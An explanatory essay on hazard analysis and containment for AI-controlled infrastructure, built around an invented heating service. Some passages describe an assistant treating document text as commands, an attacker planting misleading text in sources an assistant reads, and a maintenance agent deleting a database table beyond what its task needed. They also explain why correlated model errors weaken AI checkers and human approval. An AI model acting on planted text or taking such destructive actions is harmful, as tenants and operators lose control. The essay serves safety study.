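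Language models also share errors when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

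This is less strange than the comparison with random choice suggests, because a hard question often has one tempting wrong answer that people choose too. Whatever the reason, shared mistakes make one model a less reliable check on another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a mistake as correct whenever it made the same one.

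Adding more models does not solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 questions, but they were right on only 90.9% of those. Independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of these errors may be debatable, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and people often disagreed.

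Researchers can express this loss as an equivalent number of independent models. If *n* models have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they are worth about:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

The correlation between models' errors, *ρ*, is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if they always err together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured it for models that judged which of two responses was better. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, *ρ* was 0.56. The three models together were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3/(1 + 2 × 0.56)).

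| Panel tested by Hossain and colleagues | Worth in independent judges | Majority verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| The three models above | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and five smaller open models | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The smaller models added a lot of independent evidence because they made different mistakes from the leading models. But they also made more mistakes, so the largest panel was slightly less accurate than the panel of three. An assessor who wants a checker that makes different mistakes may therefore have to accept a less accurate one.

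For the heating service, suppose the assistant misreads 1 request in 100, and so does a second model that checks it. If their errors are independent, both misread the same request about once in 10,000 times. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the probability is:

0.01² + 0.56 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0056

This is about 1 in 180. The checker would misread more than half of the requests that the assistant misread. It might misread some of them differently, in which case the disagreement would still raise an alarm. But when a tenant writes, "I'm away till Sunday but Mum's staying", both models could easily miss that someone will still be home. The 0.56 comes from a very different task, so the landlord would need to measure the correlation on tenants' requests.

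The overlap between an assistant's errors and its checker's has to be measured even when the two come from different companies. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor names weak evidence of independence, because companies train on overlapping data, and recommends measuring again after every model update. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to improve on. A trial may also contain too few errors to measure the overlap well. With an error rate of 1 in 100, a trial of 1,000 requests would contain only about ten of the assistant's mistakes. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can establish independence for systems that must almost never fail.

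### From text to action

A shared misreading is more serious if the model can act on it. Conventional software usually keeps commands separate from the information it processes. A language model receives both as text, and nothing reliably prevents it from treating a description as an instruction.

Suppose a repair ticket from last month contains the note, "Heating off in Block C until the new pump arrives." A tenant in Block C asks the assistant why her flat was cold in December. The assistant finds the ticket, treats the note as a current instruction and turns off the whole block's heating. Every other system worked normally, and nobody attacked the service. An attacker could exploit the same weakness, though, by planting a misleading sentence where the assistant would read it.

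Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a hypothetical scenario with a similar danger in an electricity grid. An attacker tampers with a document source that an AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks consistent with normal procedure, and a tired operator under time pressure accepts it. Other software then reuses the false information, which delays the recovery. Because the scenario is hypothetical, it provides no evidence of how often this might happen. But it illustrates that human approval is not an independent check if the operator knows only what the assistant has reported.

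The usual safeguard is to limit what an AI agent can do. Thapa and colleagues recommend narrow permissions, human approval for some actions and a way to undo changes. Allowing the assistant to change only the flat of the tenant talking to it would have prevented the accident in Block C, but would not have helped if it had misunderstood a request about her own flat.

Some agents can also change the software they run on. Suppose the landlord's staff ask a maintenance agent to speed up the database. The agent deletes a table that no program has read for five months. The gateways use that table only when the clocks change, so nothing goes wrong until the last Sunday in March, when the heating schedules in all 2,000 flats fail to update.

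A human engineer with the same permissions could have made this mistake, and it would be fair to blame the permissions. The agent still increases the risk if it makes many more changes than an engineer would, because a dependency map can then go out of date in an afternoon. Asking another model to review the changes may not help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that AI reviewers, however many there are, judge software against a specification they did not write and cannot question. If the specification omits the clock change, they could all approve the deletion.

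### Agents that react to one another

Agents can also cause harm when each responds sensibly to the conditions the others create. Darius and colleagues explore scenarios in a smart electricity grid where trading agents copy one another and destabilise prices, or keep prices high without agreeing to do so. Agents may also develop ways of communicating that nobody designed.

As an invented example of the first kind, suppose 100 buildings on one electricity cable have electric heating, and an agent in each building chooses whether to heat at 2 a.m. or 4 a.m. The price at each hour rises with the number of buildings using power then. On the first night, 60 buildings choose 2 a.m. and 40 choose 4 a.m., so 4 a.m. is cheaper. Each agent chooses the hour that was cheaper the night before, so all 100 choose 4 a.m. on the second night, 2 a.m. on the third, and keep switching every night. If the cable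 can supply only 70 buildings at once, it is overloaded every night from the second onwards.

Each agent follows a rule that would save money if it were the only agent, so a test with a single building would appear to succeed. Allowing only one in ten of the buildings at the more expensive hour to switch each night would keep the buildings split almost evenly between the two hours. An engineer could also find this problem with a few lines of arithmetic.

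The agents in this example follow fixed rules and need no AI. Language models could make the outcome harder to calculate, because their responses vary and a supplier can update many agents on the same day. Shared errors also matter, because agents that misread a situation in the same way tend to respond in the same way. Darius and colleagues think research on these system-wide risks has only just begun. Their study identifies risks by constructing scenarios, so an assessor can use it as a list of possibilities to check, but not to estimate how likely they are.

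### Finding defects and rushing to repair them

AI can also make connected systems safer by finding latent defects so that people can repair them. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that leading AI models found thousands of software vulnerabilities within a few months.

AI may also write more reliable software. In the repeat of the missile experiment, 27 of the agents' 48 programs never failed, compared with six of the students' 27. Shape of Code cautions that later human programmers also did much better than those students, who may have been inexperienced.

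A forecasting model could also help the landlord detect faults sooner. Suppose it predicts that a flat will warm by 1°C in the hour after its valve opens, and the sensor shows no change. The service could report a stuck valve within the hour, whereas an alarm that goes off below 16°C might not sound until evening. The benefit depends on how often the warnings are wrong. If 1% of healthy flats set off a false alarm each day, caretakers would get about 20 false alarms daily and might start to ignore the warnings.

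Finding more defects leads to more repairs, and each repair can introduce a new fault. Suppose a company installs ten security patches a month, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious outage. It can expect one such outage about every eight years. If AI finds enough defects to raise the number to 50 patches a month, and haste doubles the risk from each patch, the company can expect one every ten months.

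In November 2026, some officials blamed this process for a series of outages. Within about a week, failures affected Microsoft's email service, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA), among others. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the authorities had ruled out cyberattacks. He attributed the outages to companies patching vulnerabilities "on much larger scale" than before. Deutscher also quotes the chief executive of a software-testing company, who says firms are deploying fixes without fully understanding how they affect connected systems. He may well be right, though he has a commercial interest in making this claim.

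Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, reports this explanation and a rival one from John Herrman of *New York* magazine, who thinks the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence". Herrman still expects outages to become routine because so much depends on fragile software.

Whether coincidence is plausible depends on how often big outages normally happen. If they occur independently at a steady average rate, the chance that at least one calendar week in a year has four or more is as follows.

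| Average frequency of big outages | Chance of such a week in a year |
|---|---|
| Once a month | 0.5% |
| Once a fortnight | 9% |
| Once a week | 63% |

Coincidence therefore explains the cluster well if smaller failures count, but poorly if only rare disasters do. The United outage lasted 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights, so it might have received little attention in another week. Journalists look harder for outages after a big one, which makes any cluster seem larger.

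Public details of the outages only weakly support Clayton's explanation. Microsoft's outage involved a defective fix, but the company said the cause was unrelated to AI. The FAA's trouble began with a router, and the NSA gave no cause. Officials may have unpublished evidence. A convincing case would show, for each outage, which patch caused it and whether AI had found the vulnerability it was meant to fix. It would also compare the number of outages per patch with that of earlier years, since more patches could produce more outages even if companies were as careful as before.

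Even if Clayton is right, leaving a vulnerability open is also risky. Cloudflare argues that the architecture around a vulnerability matters more than the speed of the patch. For example, the landlord's message service accepts connections from the internet, so a serious flaw there may need a patch the same night. If a valve can be reached only through its own gateway, a flaw in it may be able to wait while staff try the update in one building.

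## Searching for dangerous interactions before launch

A dependency map shows that the assistant and the forecasting model both influence the same heating valve, but not how that could hurt a tenant. Working that out is called hazard analysis, and engineers have several methods for it. Each method has a different starting point, so a danger that is obvious with one can be very hard to find with another.

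### Where each method starts

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a single part. The analyst lists the ways the part can fail, works out how each failure would affect the rest of the system, and scores it for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives the failure's priority. Here are four rows for the heating service, with invented scores from 1 to 10. In this example, each gateway has its own thermostat, which holds 18°C if targets stop arriving.

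| Part and failure | Effect on the flat | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor battery dies | A stale reading keeps the valve nearly shut | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
| Valve motor sticks shut | No heat | 9 | 4 | 5 | 180 |
| Forecasting model stops | The gateway's thermostat holds 18°C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Assistant stops | Tenants' adjustments end and flats return to the standard 19°C | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |

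With these scores, the landlord would deal with batteries and motors first, which is sensible because worn-out parts probably cause most cold flats. But the analyst considers one failure at a time and normally assumes that everything else is working, so dangers that arise only when two parts interact are easy to miss.

Fault tree analysis works backward from an accident, such as a frail tenant falling ill in a cold flat, to its causes, and then to the causes of those causes. An "or" gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an "and" gate joins causes that must occur together. For example, the flat goes cold if the valve sticks shut, or if the gateway loses its connection and the thermostat also fails. Engineers call the smallest combinations of causes that produce the accident "cut sets".

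A fault tree can include combinations of failures, but it covers only the accident at the top. A tree for flats getting too cold leaves out overheating, and any branch can lack a cause the analyst didn't think of.

In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), Leveson's method, the analyst looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, even if every part is working. For example, opening a heating valve fully is right on a freezing morning but dangerous in a flat that is already at 29°C. Because the method concentrates on control, it is an indirect way to find ordinary wear. It can also overlook dangers that no command affects, such as a leaking sensor battery.

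The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which starts from ordinary variation in how people and machines work. The analyst describes each activity, what it depends on and how it normally varies, then looks for variations that could reinforce one another.

Suppose a program finishes a list of cold flats at 8:45 every evening and a caretaker reads it at 9:00. On very cold nights, the list is longer and takes until 8:55, and the caretaker, expecting to be busy, starts at 8:50. Either change alone would be harmless, but together they leave the caretaker working from yesterday's list on the coldest nights. FRAM suits problems like this one, but it is hard to use before launch because nobody has yet done the work that the analyst needs to observe.

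### Applying STPA to the heating service

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages. The analyst first agrees with the people affected on which losses to prevent. For the heating service, the main losses are harm to a tenant from cold and harm to a tenant from heat. The analyst then identifies hazards that could lead to those losses, which might include an occupied flat staying below 16°C for more than two hours. Each hazard is reversed to give a safety constraint, in this case that an occupied flat must not stay below 16°C for more than two hours.

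In the second stage, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what can give commands and what information comes back. People and programs both count as controllers. A simplified version for one flat looks like this:

| Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Requests to the assistant | How the room feels, the assistant's replies |
| Assistant | Raise or lower the target for a set time | Requests, the target last sent to the valve |
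| Forecasting model | Set the flat's basic target | Room temperature, weather forecast |
| Gateway | Open or close the valve | Room temperature, the target |
| Office staff | Override any target | A screen with the room temperature and target |

The third stage is to take each command and consider four ways it could be unsafe. It could be missing, wrongly given, mistimed, or applied for the wrong length of time. For the assistant's command to raise or lower the target, the analyst might write:

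| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | A tenant writes that she is freezing, and the assistant replies politely but leaves the target alone |
| Wrongly given | The assistant lowers the target to 14°C for a tenant who is away, although her mother is staying in the flat |
| Mistimed | A tenant asks for a warm flat by 7 a.m., and the assistant waits until 7 to raise the target |
| Wrong duration | An adjustment ends while the flat still needs it |

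The analyst does not yet consider how likely these errors are or whether safeguards already exist. Otherwise, they might cross out the last row because the flat returns to 19°C when an adjustment ends.

The fourth stage is to work out what could cause each unsafe command. Possible causes include broken equipment, missing feedback, pressure from managers, and a controller's incorrect model of what it controls.

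### Two programs that correct each other

Suppose a tenant comes home from hospital and asks for 21°C for a week. The assistant adds enough to the forecasting model's basic target to bring it up to 21°C.

The forecasting model also corrects its basic target for each flat every night. It lowers the target by 1°C if the flat has been warmer than the standard 19°C over the past day, and raises it by 1°C if the flat has been colder. The forecasting team added this rule because some flats get more sun than others.

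| Time | Model's basic target | Assistant's adjustment | Target sent to the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 19°C | +2°C | 21°C |
| Day 2 | 18°C | +3°C | 21°C |
| Day 3 | 17°C | +4°C | 21°C |
| Day 5 | 15°C | +6°C | 21°C |
| Day 8 | 12°C | +9°C | 21°C |
| Day 8, after the week ends | 12°C | None | 12°C |

For a week, the tenant is comfortable and staff see a normal target and temperature. Then the assistant removes its adjustment on schedule, the target falls to 12°C and the valve shuts. The model can raise its basic target by only 1°C a night, so unless somebody intervenes, the target will take another week to return to 19°C.

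No part has failed. The sensor was accurate, every message arrived, and both programs followed their rules. The gateway's thermostat doesn't take over, because the gateway is still receiving valid targets.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) gives four conditions for safe control that help locate the flaw. A controller needs a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of how it behaves. The forecasting model has no data on the tenant's request, and its designers assumed that any extra warmth came from something like sunshine, so it corrects for a problem that doesn't exist.

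The analyst can turn this into requirements:

- The assistant must pass each request to the forecasting model, which must leave requested heat out of its nightly correction.
- Before removing an adjustment, the assistant must check what target would remain.
- Staff must get an alert when an adjustment exceeds 3°C. In this example, the alert would go off on day 3, five days before the flat went cold.
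- The gateway must refuse any target below 16°C unless staff have confirmed that the flat is empty.

The last requirement is probably the most useful because it doesn't depend on anticipating the cause. It would also help the tenant in the open-door example and the mother whose daughter is away. But it changes the control structure, so the analyst has to consider the four problems again. For example, if a radiator is leaking in an occupied flat, staff need to be able to shut the valve.

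The failure-modes table gave the assistant stopping a priority of 16, the lowest of the four. The effect listed in that row is correct on day 1, but on day 8 the same failure would leave a tenant just out of hospital with a target temperature of 12°C. The analyst would have missed this by assuming the forecasting model was in its usual state when the assistant stopped.

A fault tree might have worked better, since its author would have had to consider how the target could be too low. But many people would list "forecasting error" and "assistant error" as the causes and stop there, although both programs followed their own rules.

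In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers met a related problem with adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings. Williams and Yampolskiy explain that such a controller could run smoothly for a long time, suddenly make the equipment oscillate, and then settle down again. During the smooth periods, the measurements varied too little for the controller to estimate its settings properly, so the settings drifted. The oscillation then made the measurements vary enough for the controller to correct them. This behaviour, known as "bursting", appeared only when the controller was running the real equipment, and designers could not predict it. Even a careful analysis on paper may therefore miss some interactions.

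### Comparisons of the methods

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, tried six hazard analysis methods on control systems from nuclear plants. It presented the results to a committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), also records the committee's objections.

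One example was an emergency pump that uses a steam turbine to force water into a reactor. When operators at one plant tested it, the pump shut itself down, and it did the same when they tried again. The reason was an unlucky interaction:

1. A closed steam valve leaked slightly, so the turbine was already turning at about 700 revolutions per minute (rpm). The control room had no display of turbine speed.
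2. The operators started the test, and the steam valve began to open.
3. The control software treated this as a real demand for water only once it received a signal that the valve was 17% open.
4. To protect the turbine, the software cut off the steam if the speed reached 1,000 rpm before that signal arrived. From a standing start this could not happen, but from 700 rpm it did.

EPRI gave a diagram of the system to two researchers at MIT, where Leveson works, without telling them what had gone wrong. Three days later they sent back a list of possible causes they had found using STPA, which included the real cause. The EPRI presenter said that neither FMEA nor a fault tree would have revealed the problem.

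This was a good test because the researchers did not know the answer. But it was a single case with expert analysts, and no equally expert FMEA team received the same diagram. One committee member pointed out that the steam valve had leaked, so not everything had worked properly. Another said that designers of emergency diesel generators had known to bypass this sort of protection 50 years earlier. An engineer with that experience might have spotted the flaw without STPA.

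In another EPRI example, the team used a different method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), to find a failure they had missed in their FMEA. The system controlled a plant's cooling-water pumps, and the failure was in a backplane, the circuit board that several communication modules plug into. The team had missed it even though some members had done FMEAs for about 30 years. In a HAZOP, which comes from the chemical industry, a team takes each function of the system and applies guide words such as "no" or "more" to imagine how it could depart from its purpose. The EPRI team needed a trained facilitator, who took them through the method at least twice.

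In the real event, technicians replacing a failed communication module dropped a screw, which short-circuited the backplane and disabled a second module. Without a signal, valves closed by default, which left too few pumps running, and the plant shut down. A fault tree had already shown that losing two control components could cause a shutdown, and the HAZOP showed how one cause could disable both. However, the EPRI team knew about the event before the HAZOP, so this example is weaker evidence than the blind test.

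EPRI doubted that any single method would be both thorough and affordable, and recommended combining methods. For the heating service, this could mean using FMEA for valves and batteries, which have failure records, and STPA wherever two controllers affect the same flat.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared three of the methods more directly. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, one each on train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. For each task, the group had two hours of training and up to two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

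| Method | Average share of all requirements listed | Average share of the types of requirement | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA's advantage in effectiveness was statistically significant over both FMEA (p = .021) and fault trees (p = .001). It took 22 minutes longer than FMEA, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner count as lower efficiency, but students using STPA listed about 10% more items per minute than those using FMEA.

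The shares in the second column add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that the researchers added the lists together without removing requirements that appeared on more than one. If so, a group could increase its share by splitting one requirement into two. The shares also don't show how important each requirement was, or which dangers all the groups missed. The comparison comes from only nine lists, three for each method, written by students with little experience of safety analysis. It is decent evidence that STPA helps beginners write down more requirements of more types, but much weaker evidence that it helps them find more of the dangers that matter.

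Google has also tried using STPA to find reliability problems in its services. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. John Thomas, one of the MIT researchers in the EPRI test, co-wrote Google's account. Much of the favourable evidence therefore comes from people who develop or teach the method, and they may be better at using it than most assessors.

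### STPA for AI systems

Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent working inside an AI company, using a published outline of the argument that this arrangement could be safe. Mylius identified both technical causes of harm, such as a faulty memory reset, and organisational ones. For example, staff might detect a problem but lack the authority to shut the agent down while colleagues were rushing to finish a project.

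This shows how the method can include people and management, but it is a weak test because the outline was not meant to be exhaustive, so a structured analysis was bound to add something. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might have found the same causes, and recommends trying STPA on a real system with its developers' help.

He also found that leading AI companies' safety frameworks described workshops and discussions among experts but no systematic way to identify hazards. Even if the assistant's supplier did a thorough analysis, it would probably not know about the forecasting model's nightly correction, so the landlord would still have to analyse the assistant's commands in the heating service.

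Dobbe uses the example of a model that predicts crime to show why it is not enough to examine an AI model by itself. Suppose its developers test it for bias and are satisfied with the results. If police officers already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, they will make more arrests there, and a model retrained on those arrests can learn to send officers back to the same places.

Dobbe therefore recommends drawing the boundary of the analysis widely enough to include any conditions that the designers can partly control. In his example, these include where the data comes from and how officers use the predictions. For the heating service, they might include the landlord's contract with the company that runs the heating. If that company earns a bonus for saving gas, its staff may be slow to question a low target. An analyst who looks only at the software would have no reason to consider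 the bonus.

A wider boundary means more work, and every analysis has to stop somewhere. The analyst should write down what lies outside the boundary and who is responsible for it. Otherwise, the landlord and the boiler contractor could each assume that the other has considered what happens when 200 valves open at once.

### Long lists without probabilities

A thorough analysis can produce more possibilities than anyone has time to deal with. Thomas (2018) shows part of the MIT researchers' list for the emergency pump, which gives 14 possible causes involving wrong, missing or late feedback for a single unsafe command, with no indication of which are likely. If the heating service has 12 commands and the analyst considers four problems for each, there are 48 questions to answer. If half of them lead to an unsafe command and each unsafe command has 14 causes, the list for the heating service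 will have 336 entries.

To demonstrate the method on the pump, EPRI's team analyzed only one command, but in every combination of two plant conditions, three valve positions, three turbine speeds, three rates of water flow and two states of the start signal. This produced a table of 108 rows for just one way of giving that command. One committee member thought people would lose interest by row 38. Thomas replied that analysts could combine rows, since some conditions make others irrelevant, and that this table came down to about seven. He had also worked with an engineer who happily went through 200 rows in two days, but a landlord can't count on finding someone like that.

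Probabilities would help rank the entries. In the nuclear industry, probabilistic risk assessment combines fault trees with failure rates to estimate how often accidents will happen. This works reasonably well for parts with long failure records, such as valve motors.

Dobbe doubts that it works for AI. Developers usually train a model to make good outputs more probable, which doesn't guarantee that it will stay within safe limits. He also thinks a single score can hide many dangerous situations. In his view, assessors should expect AI models to fail and concentrate on whether the safeguards would work. Mylius similarly argues that expert judgement may be the most appropriate method when there is little data and the potential harm is severe.

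These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure for an AI component, but the landlord still has to decide what to fix first. Separating design flaws from random failures helps with this. With the rules in the hospital example, the target falls to 12°C every time a tenant's request for a week at 21°C ends. The landlord therefore needs to know how many tenants make such requests, and could estimate this from past calls to the office. If 100 tenants make one each winter, the service will set 100 flats to 12°C. It is harder to estimate how often the assistant will misread a request, although testing can put an upper limit on the rate for requests similar to those tested.

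Another way to rank causes is to ask which ones are sufficient by themselves. Williams and Clark, in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, did this by adding the unsafe commands from an STPA analysis to an ordinary fault tree. They tested the idea on a small laboratory cooling system with a pump, a valve and a tank, and looked for ways that the tank could drain. The ordinary tree had seven basic events, while the combined tree had 30. It produced 176 cut sets:

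| What the combination contains | Cut sets |
|---|---|
| Physical failures only | 12 |
| Physical failures and unsafe digital commands | 68 |
| Unsafe digital commands only | 96 |

So in more than half of the combinations, the tank could drain without any physical failure. Either of two digital components could drain it alone. The fan controller had no effect on draining, so an engineer worried only about the tank could ignore it. Williams and Clark did not estimate how often the unsafe commands would occur, but gave each a placeholder probability of 1 to sort the combinations. The 96 all-digital combinations are therefore not necessarily the most likely, but the two components that can drain the tank alone are an obvious place to start.

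The landlord could rank the requirements instead of the causes. If a 16°C minimum in the gateway deals with 80 of the 336 entries, it should come before a change that deals with three, unless those three are much more dangerous. But the landlord would have to check that the minimum works in all 80 cases, because it would not help if, for example, the sensor wrongly reported 21°C.

### What depends on the analyst

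No method finds dangers automatically. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) reports that STPA had no formal structure at the time and that people applied it ad hoc. The later tables and categories give analysts more guidance, but someone still has to judge whether each command is dangerous.

People can easily miss failure modes, as an example from the EPRI presentation shows. A committee member noticed that the failure-modes table for the cooling-water system left out valves opening or closing without a command. If the valves of two idle pumps opened together, water could flow back through those pumps, and the working pumps would have to supply more. The presenter thought that the full fault tree included this failure, but he could not explain why the table didn't. The committee member worried that readers would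 copy the published example and repeat the omission.

It is therefore worth having somebody who did not do the analysis review it. The committee also warned against having specialists each apply their own method separately, because at least one person needs to understand how all the parts fit together. So the landlord needs to bring the assistant's supplier and the forecasting team to the same meeting, preferably with a caretaker who knows how tenants use their heating.

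Language models might do part of this work. Mylius argues that breaking the analysis into small, well-defined steps makes it easier for the models to contribute, and that a written record linking each cause to a loss makes their work easier to check. He also cites Graydon and Lehman, who recommend treating the use of language models in safety arguments as experimental until further research shows it is valid.

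A language model could draft answers to the landlord's 48 questions in minutes, but it could also lengthen the list without improving it. It may also have the same weaknesses as the assistant, and the analysis would then miss the errors that the assistant is likely to make.

The landlord could try the model on past heating failures, much as EPRI tested the MIT researchers. Staff would give the model a diagram of the system as it was before each failure, without telling it what happened. The failures should come from the landlord's own records, because the model's training data may include published accidents. Staff would count how often the real cause appeared in the model's answer and how many other entries they had to read. They can probably check all of a 15-entry list before launch, but with 300 entries they may never get to the real cause.

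## Designing so that an unforeseen failure stays small

Even a careful hazard analysis will miss some dangers, but a good design can limit the damage from a failure that nobody predicted. A fuse, for example, melts when too much current flows through it, whether the cause is a damaged cable, a faulty heater or something the electrician did not foresee.

The electrician still had to know that too much current is dangerous, and the fuse won't prevent a shock from a smaller current. Similarly, the landlord can keep flats above 16°C without knowing every way they could get cold, but that minimum won't protect against a harm nobody has considered.

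The damage from a heating failure depends mainly on how many flats it affects, how cold or hot they get, and how long it lasts. Each measure below limits at least one of these. The measures are in rough order of preference, starting with those that depend on the fewest other things working.

### Carrying on without the cloud

The best protection against a lost connection is a device that can do a basic version of its job on its own. If the gateway switches to its own 18°C thermostat whenever it has received no valid target for 30 minutes, the fallback works the same way whether the cause is a cut cable, an expired certificate or a cloud outage.

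The landlord has to pay for the thermostat and maintain software that rarely runs. The thermostat doesn't take over if the gateway keeps receiving wrong targets, and it can't warm a flat if a power cut has stopped the boiler's pumps.

The fallback also has to suit the whole building, because the boiler can supply only 120 of the 200 radiators at full flow. After a long power cut, all 200 thermostats may open their valves together. Limiting each disconnected valve to 60% of full flow keeps total demand within the boiler's capacity, because 200 × 0.6 = 120. But when only one flat loses its connection, the limit makes it warm more slowly than the boiler would allow.

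Driverless cars need a similar ability. On 31 March 2026, about 80 to 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on main roads in Wuhan after losing contact with their cloud platform, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The article also describes a draft mandatory national standard, completed that June, that would require a car to respond reasonably on its own if its communications are unstable or its remote help fails.

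China has since published the standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that the standard covers cars that drive themselves within specific limits with a driver ready to take over (level 3) and cars that need no driver within set areas (level 4). Baidu's driving unit was among the companies that drafted it.

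Sun Hang, one of the drafters, explains in 华龙网's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026) that a level 4 car's fallback must not rely on a driver inside the car, and that the car should aim to stop in a safe area where it doesn't obstruct traffic. This leaves open whether the car may rely on somebody outside it. Sun does not mention lost communications, so buyers should check whether the final text kept the draft's requirement on them.

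A source quoted by Global China EV expects the standard to increase spending on backup systems, more powerful chips and safety documents, though larger production should reduce those costs over time. DGITM's *Automated road transport systems* (2024), a French government document, instead allows a system to depend on remote intervention for safety, as long as its safety demonstration includes that intervention. This could be cheaper for a small fleet, provided that the demonstration covers the case where every car needs help at once.

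### Limits the AI cannot change

The landlord can put a minimum temperature in several places, and some are much easier to get past than others.

| Where the limit is | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|
| The assistant's written instructions | The model misreads a request or ignores the instruction |
| Cloud software that checks each target | A bad update, or an agent with permission to edit the software |
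| The gateway | A bad gateway update or a wrong temperature reading |
| A mechanical stop that keeps the valve slightly open | A blocked pipe, or no hot water |

Limits further down the table are harder to defeat but harder to change. A mechanical stop would guarantee only a trickle of heat, whatever the temperature, and would make it harder to shut off a leaking radiator. The gateway is probably the best place for the 16°C minimum. If heating an empty flat to 16°C instead of 12°C costs an extra £1 a day, doing this in 100 flats for 90 days would add £9,000 to the heating bill.

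Overheating needs a separate limit. A simple thermostat with its own sensor could shut the valve at 26°C, whatever the gateway commands. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that describes such non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. They also note that, where relevant, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems call for built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

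Narrow permissions similarly limit the damage an AI agent can do. The assistant might be allowed to change the temperature only in the flat of the tenant it is talking to, by at most 3°C and for at most a week. The software that receives its commands has to enforce these limits, because the assistant might fail to follow an instruction in its prompt.

These limits still wouldn't stop a faulty model from making the same mistake in 500 separate conversations. After 50 reductions in an hour across the estate, a counter outside the model could alert staff and stop the assistant from lowering any more targets. On the first warm afternoon of spring, though, hundreds of tenants might reasonably ask for less heat, and some would have to wait.

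For actions that need more judgement, Sharma and Pursiainen describe four ways to divide authority between people and AI, shown below with examples from the heating service.

| Arrangement | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Nothing during routine operation | Raise a target by 1°C |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and step in if necessary | Adjust each flat's basic target overnight |
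| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Let an empty flat fall below 16°C |
| Human in command | Set the goals and limits | Decide which flats to heat first in a gas shortage |

Sharma and Pursiainen base their argument for this scheme on regulations and earlier research and have not tested it, but it helps show where approval is practical. Spending 30 seconds checking each of the forecasting model's 192,000 daily targets would take staff 1,600 hours a day, but they can properly review five requests a day to let a flat go below 16°C.

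### Twenty zones of 100 flats

Suppose the landlord divides the 2,000 flats into 20 zones of 100. Each zone has its own message service, database and copy of the forecasting model, and no zone can send commands to another. A fault that stays inside its zone can then affect at most 100 flats.

Earlier, we gave the forecasting model a 1 in 10,000 chance per winter of a fault that would leave all 2,000 flats cold. The table below assumes that each zone's copy has the same chance of failing. The last row also assumes that one in ten of those failures comes from a cause that affects every zone.

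| Design | Chance that at least 100 flats go cold | Chance that all 2,000 go cold | Average number of cold flats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 |
| 20 zones that fail independently | 1 in 500 | Virtually zero | 0.2 |
| 20 zones with some shared causes | About 1 in 550 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 |

With the zones, the landlord is much less likely to face a failure that affects everybody at once, but a failure somewhere in the estate becomes much more likely, and the average number of cold flats doesn't fall. This is usually a good trade if staff can cope with 100 cold flats but not with 2,000. The zones cost more to run because each needs its own spare capacity.

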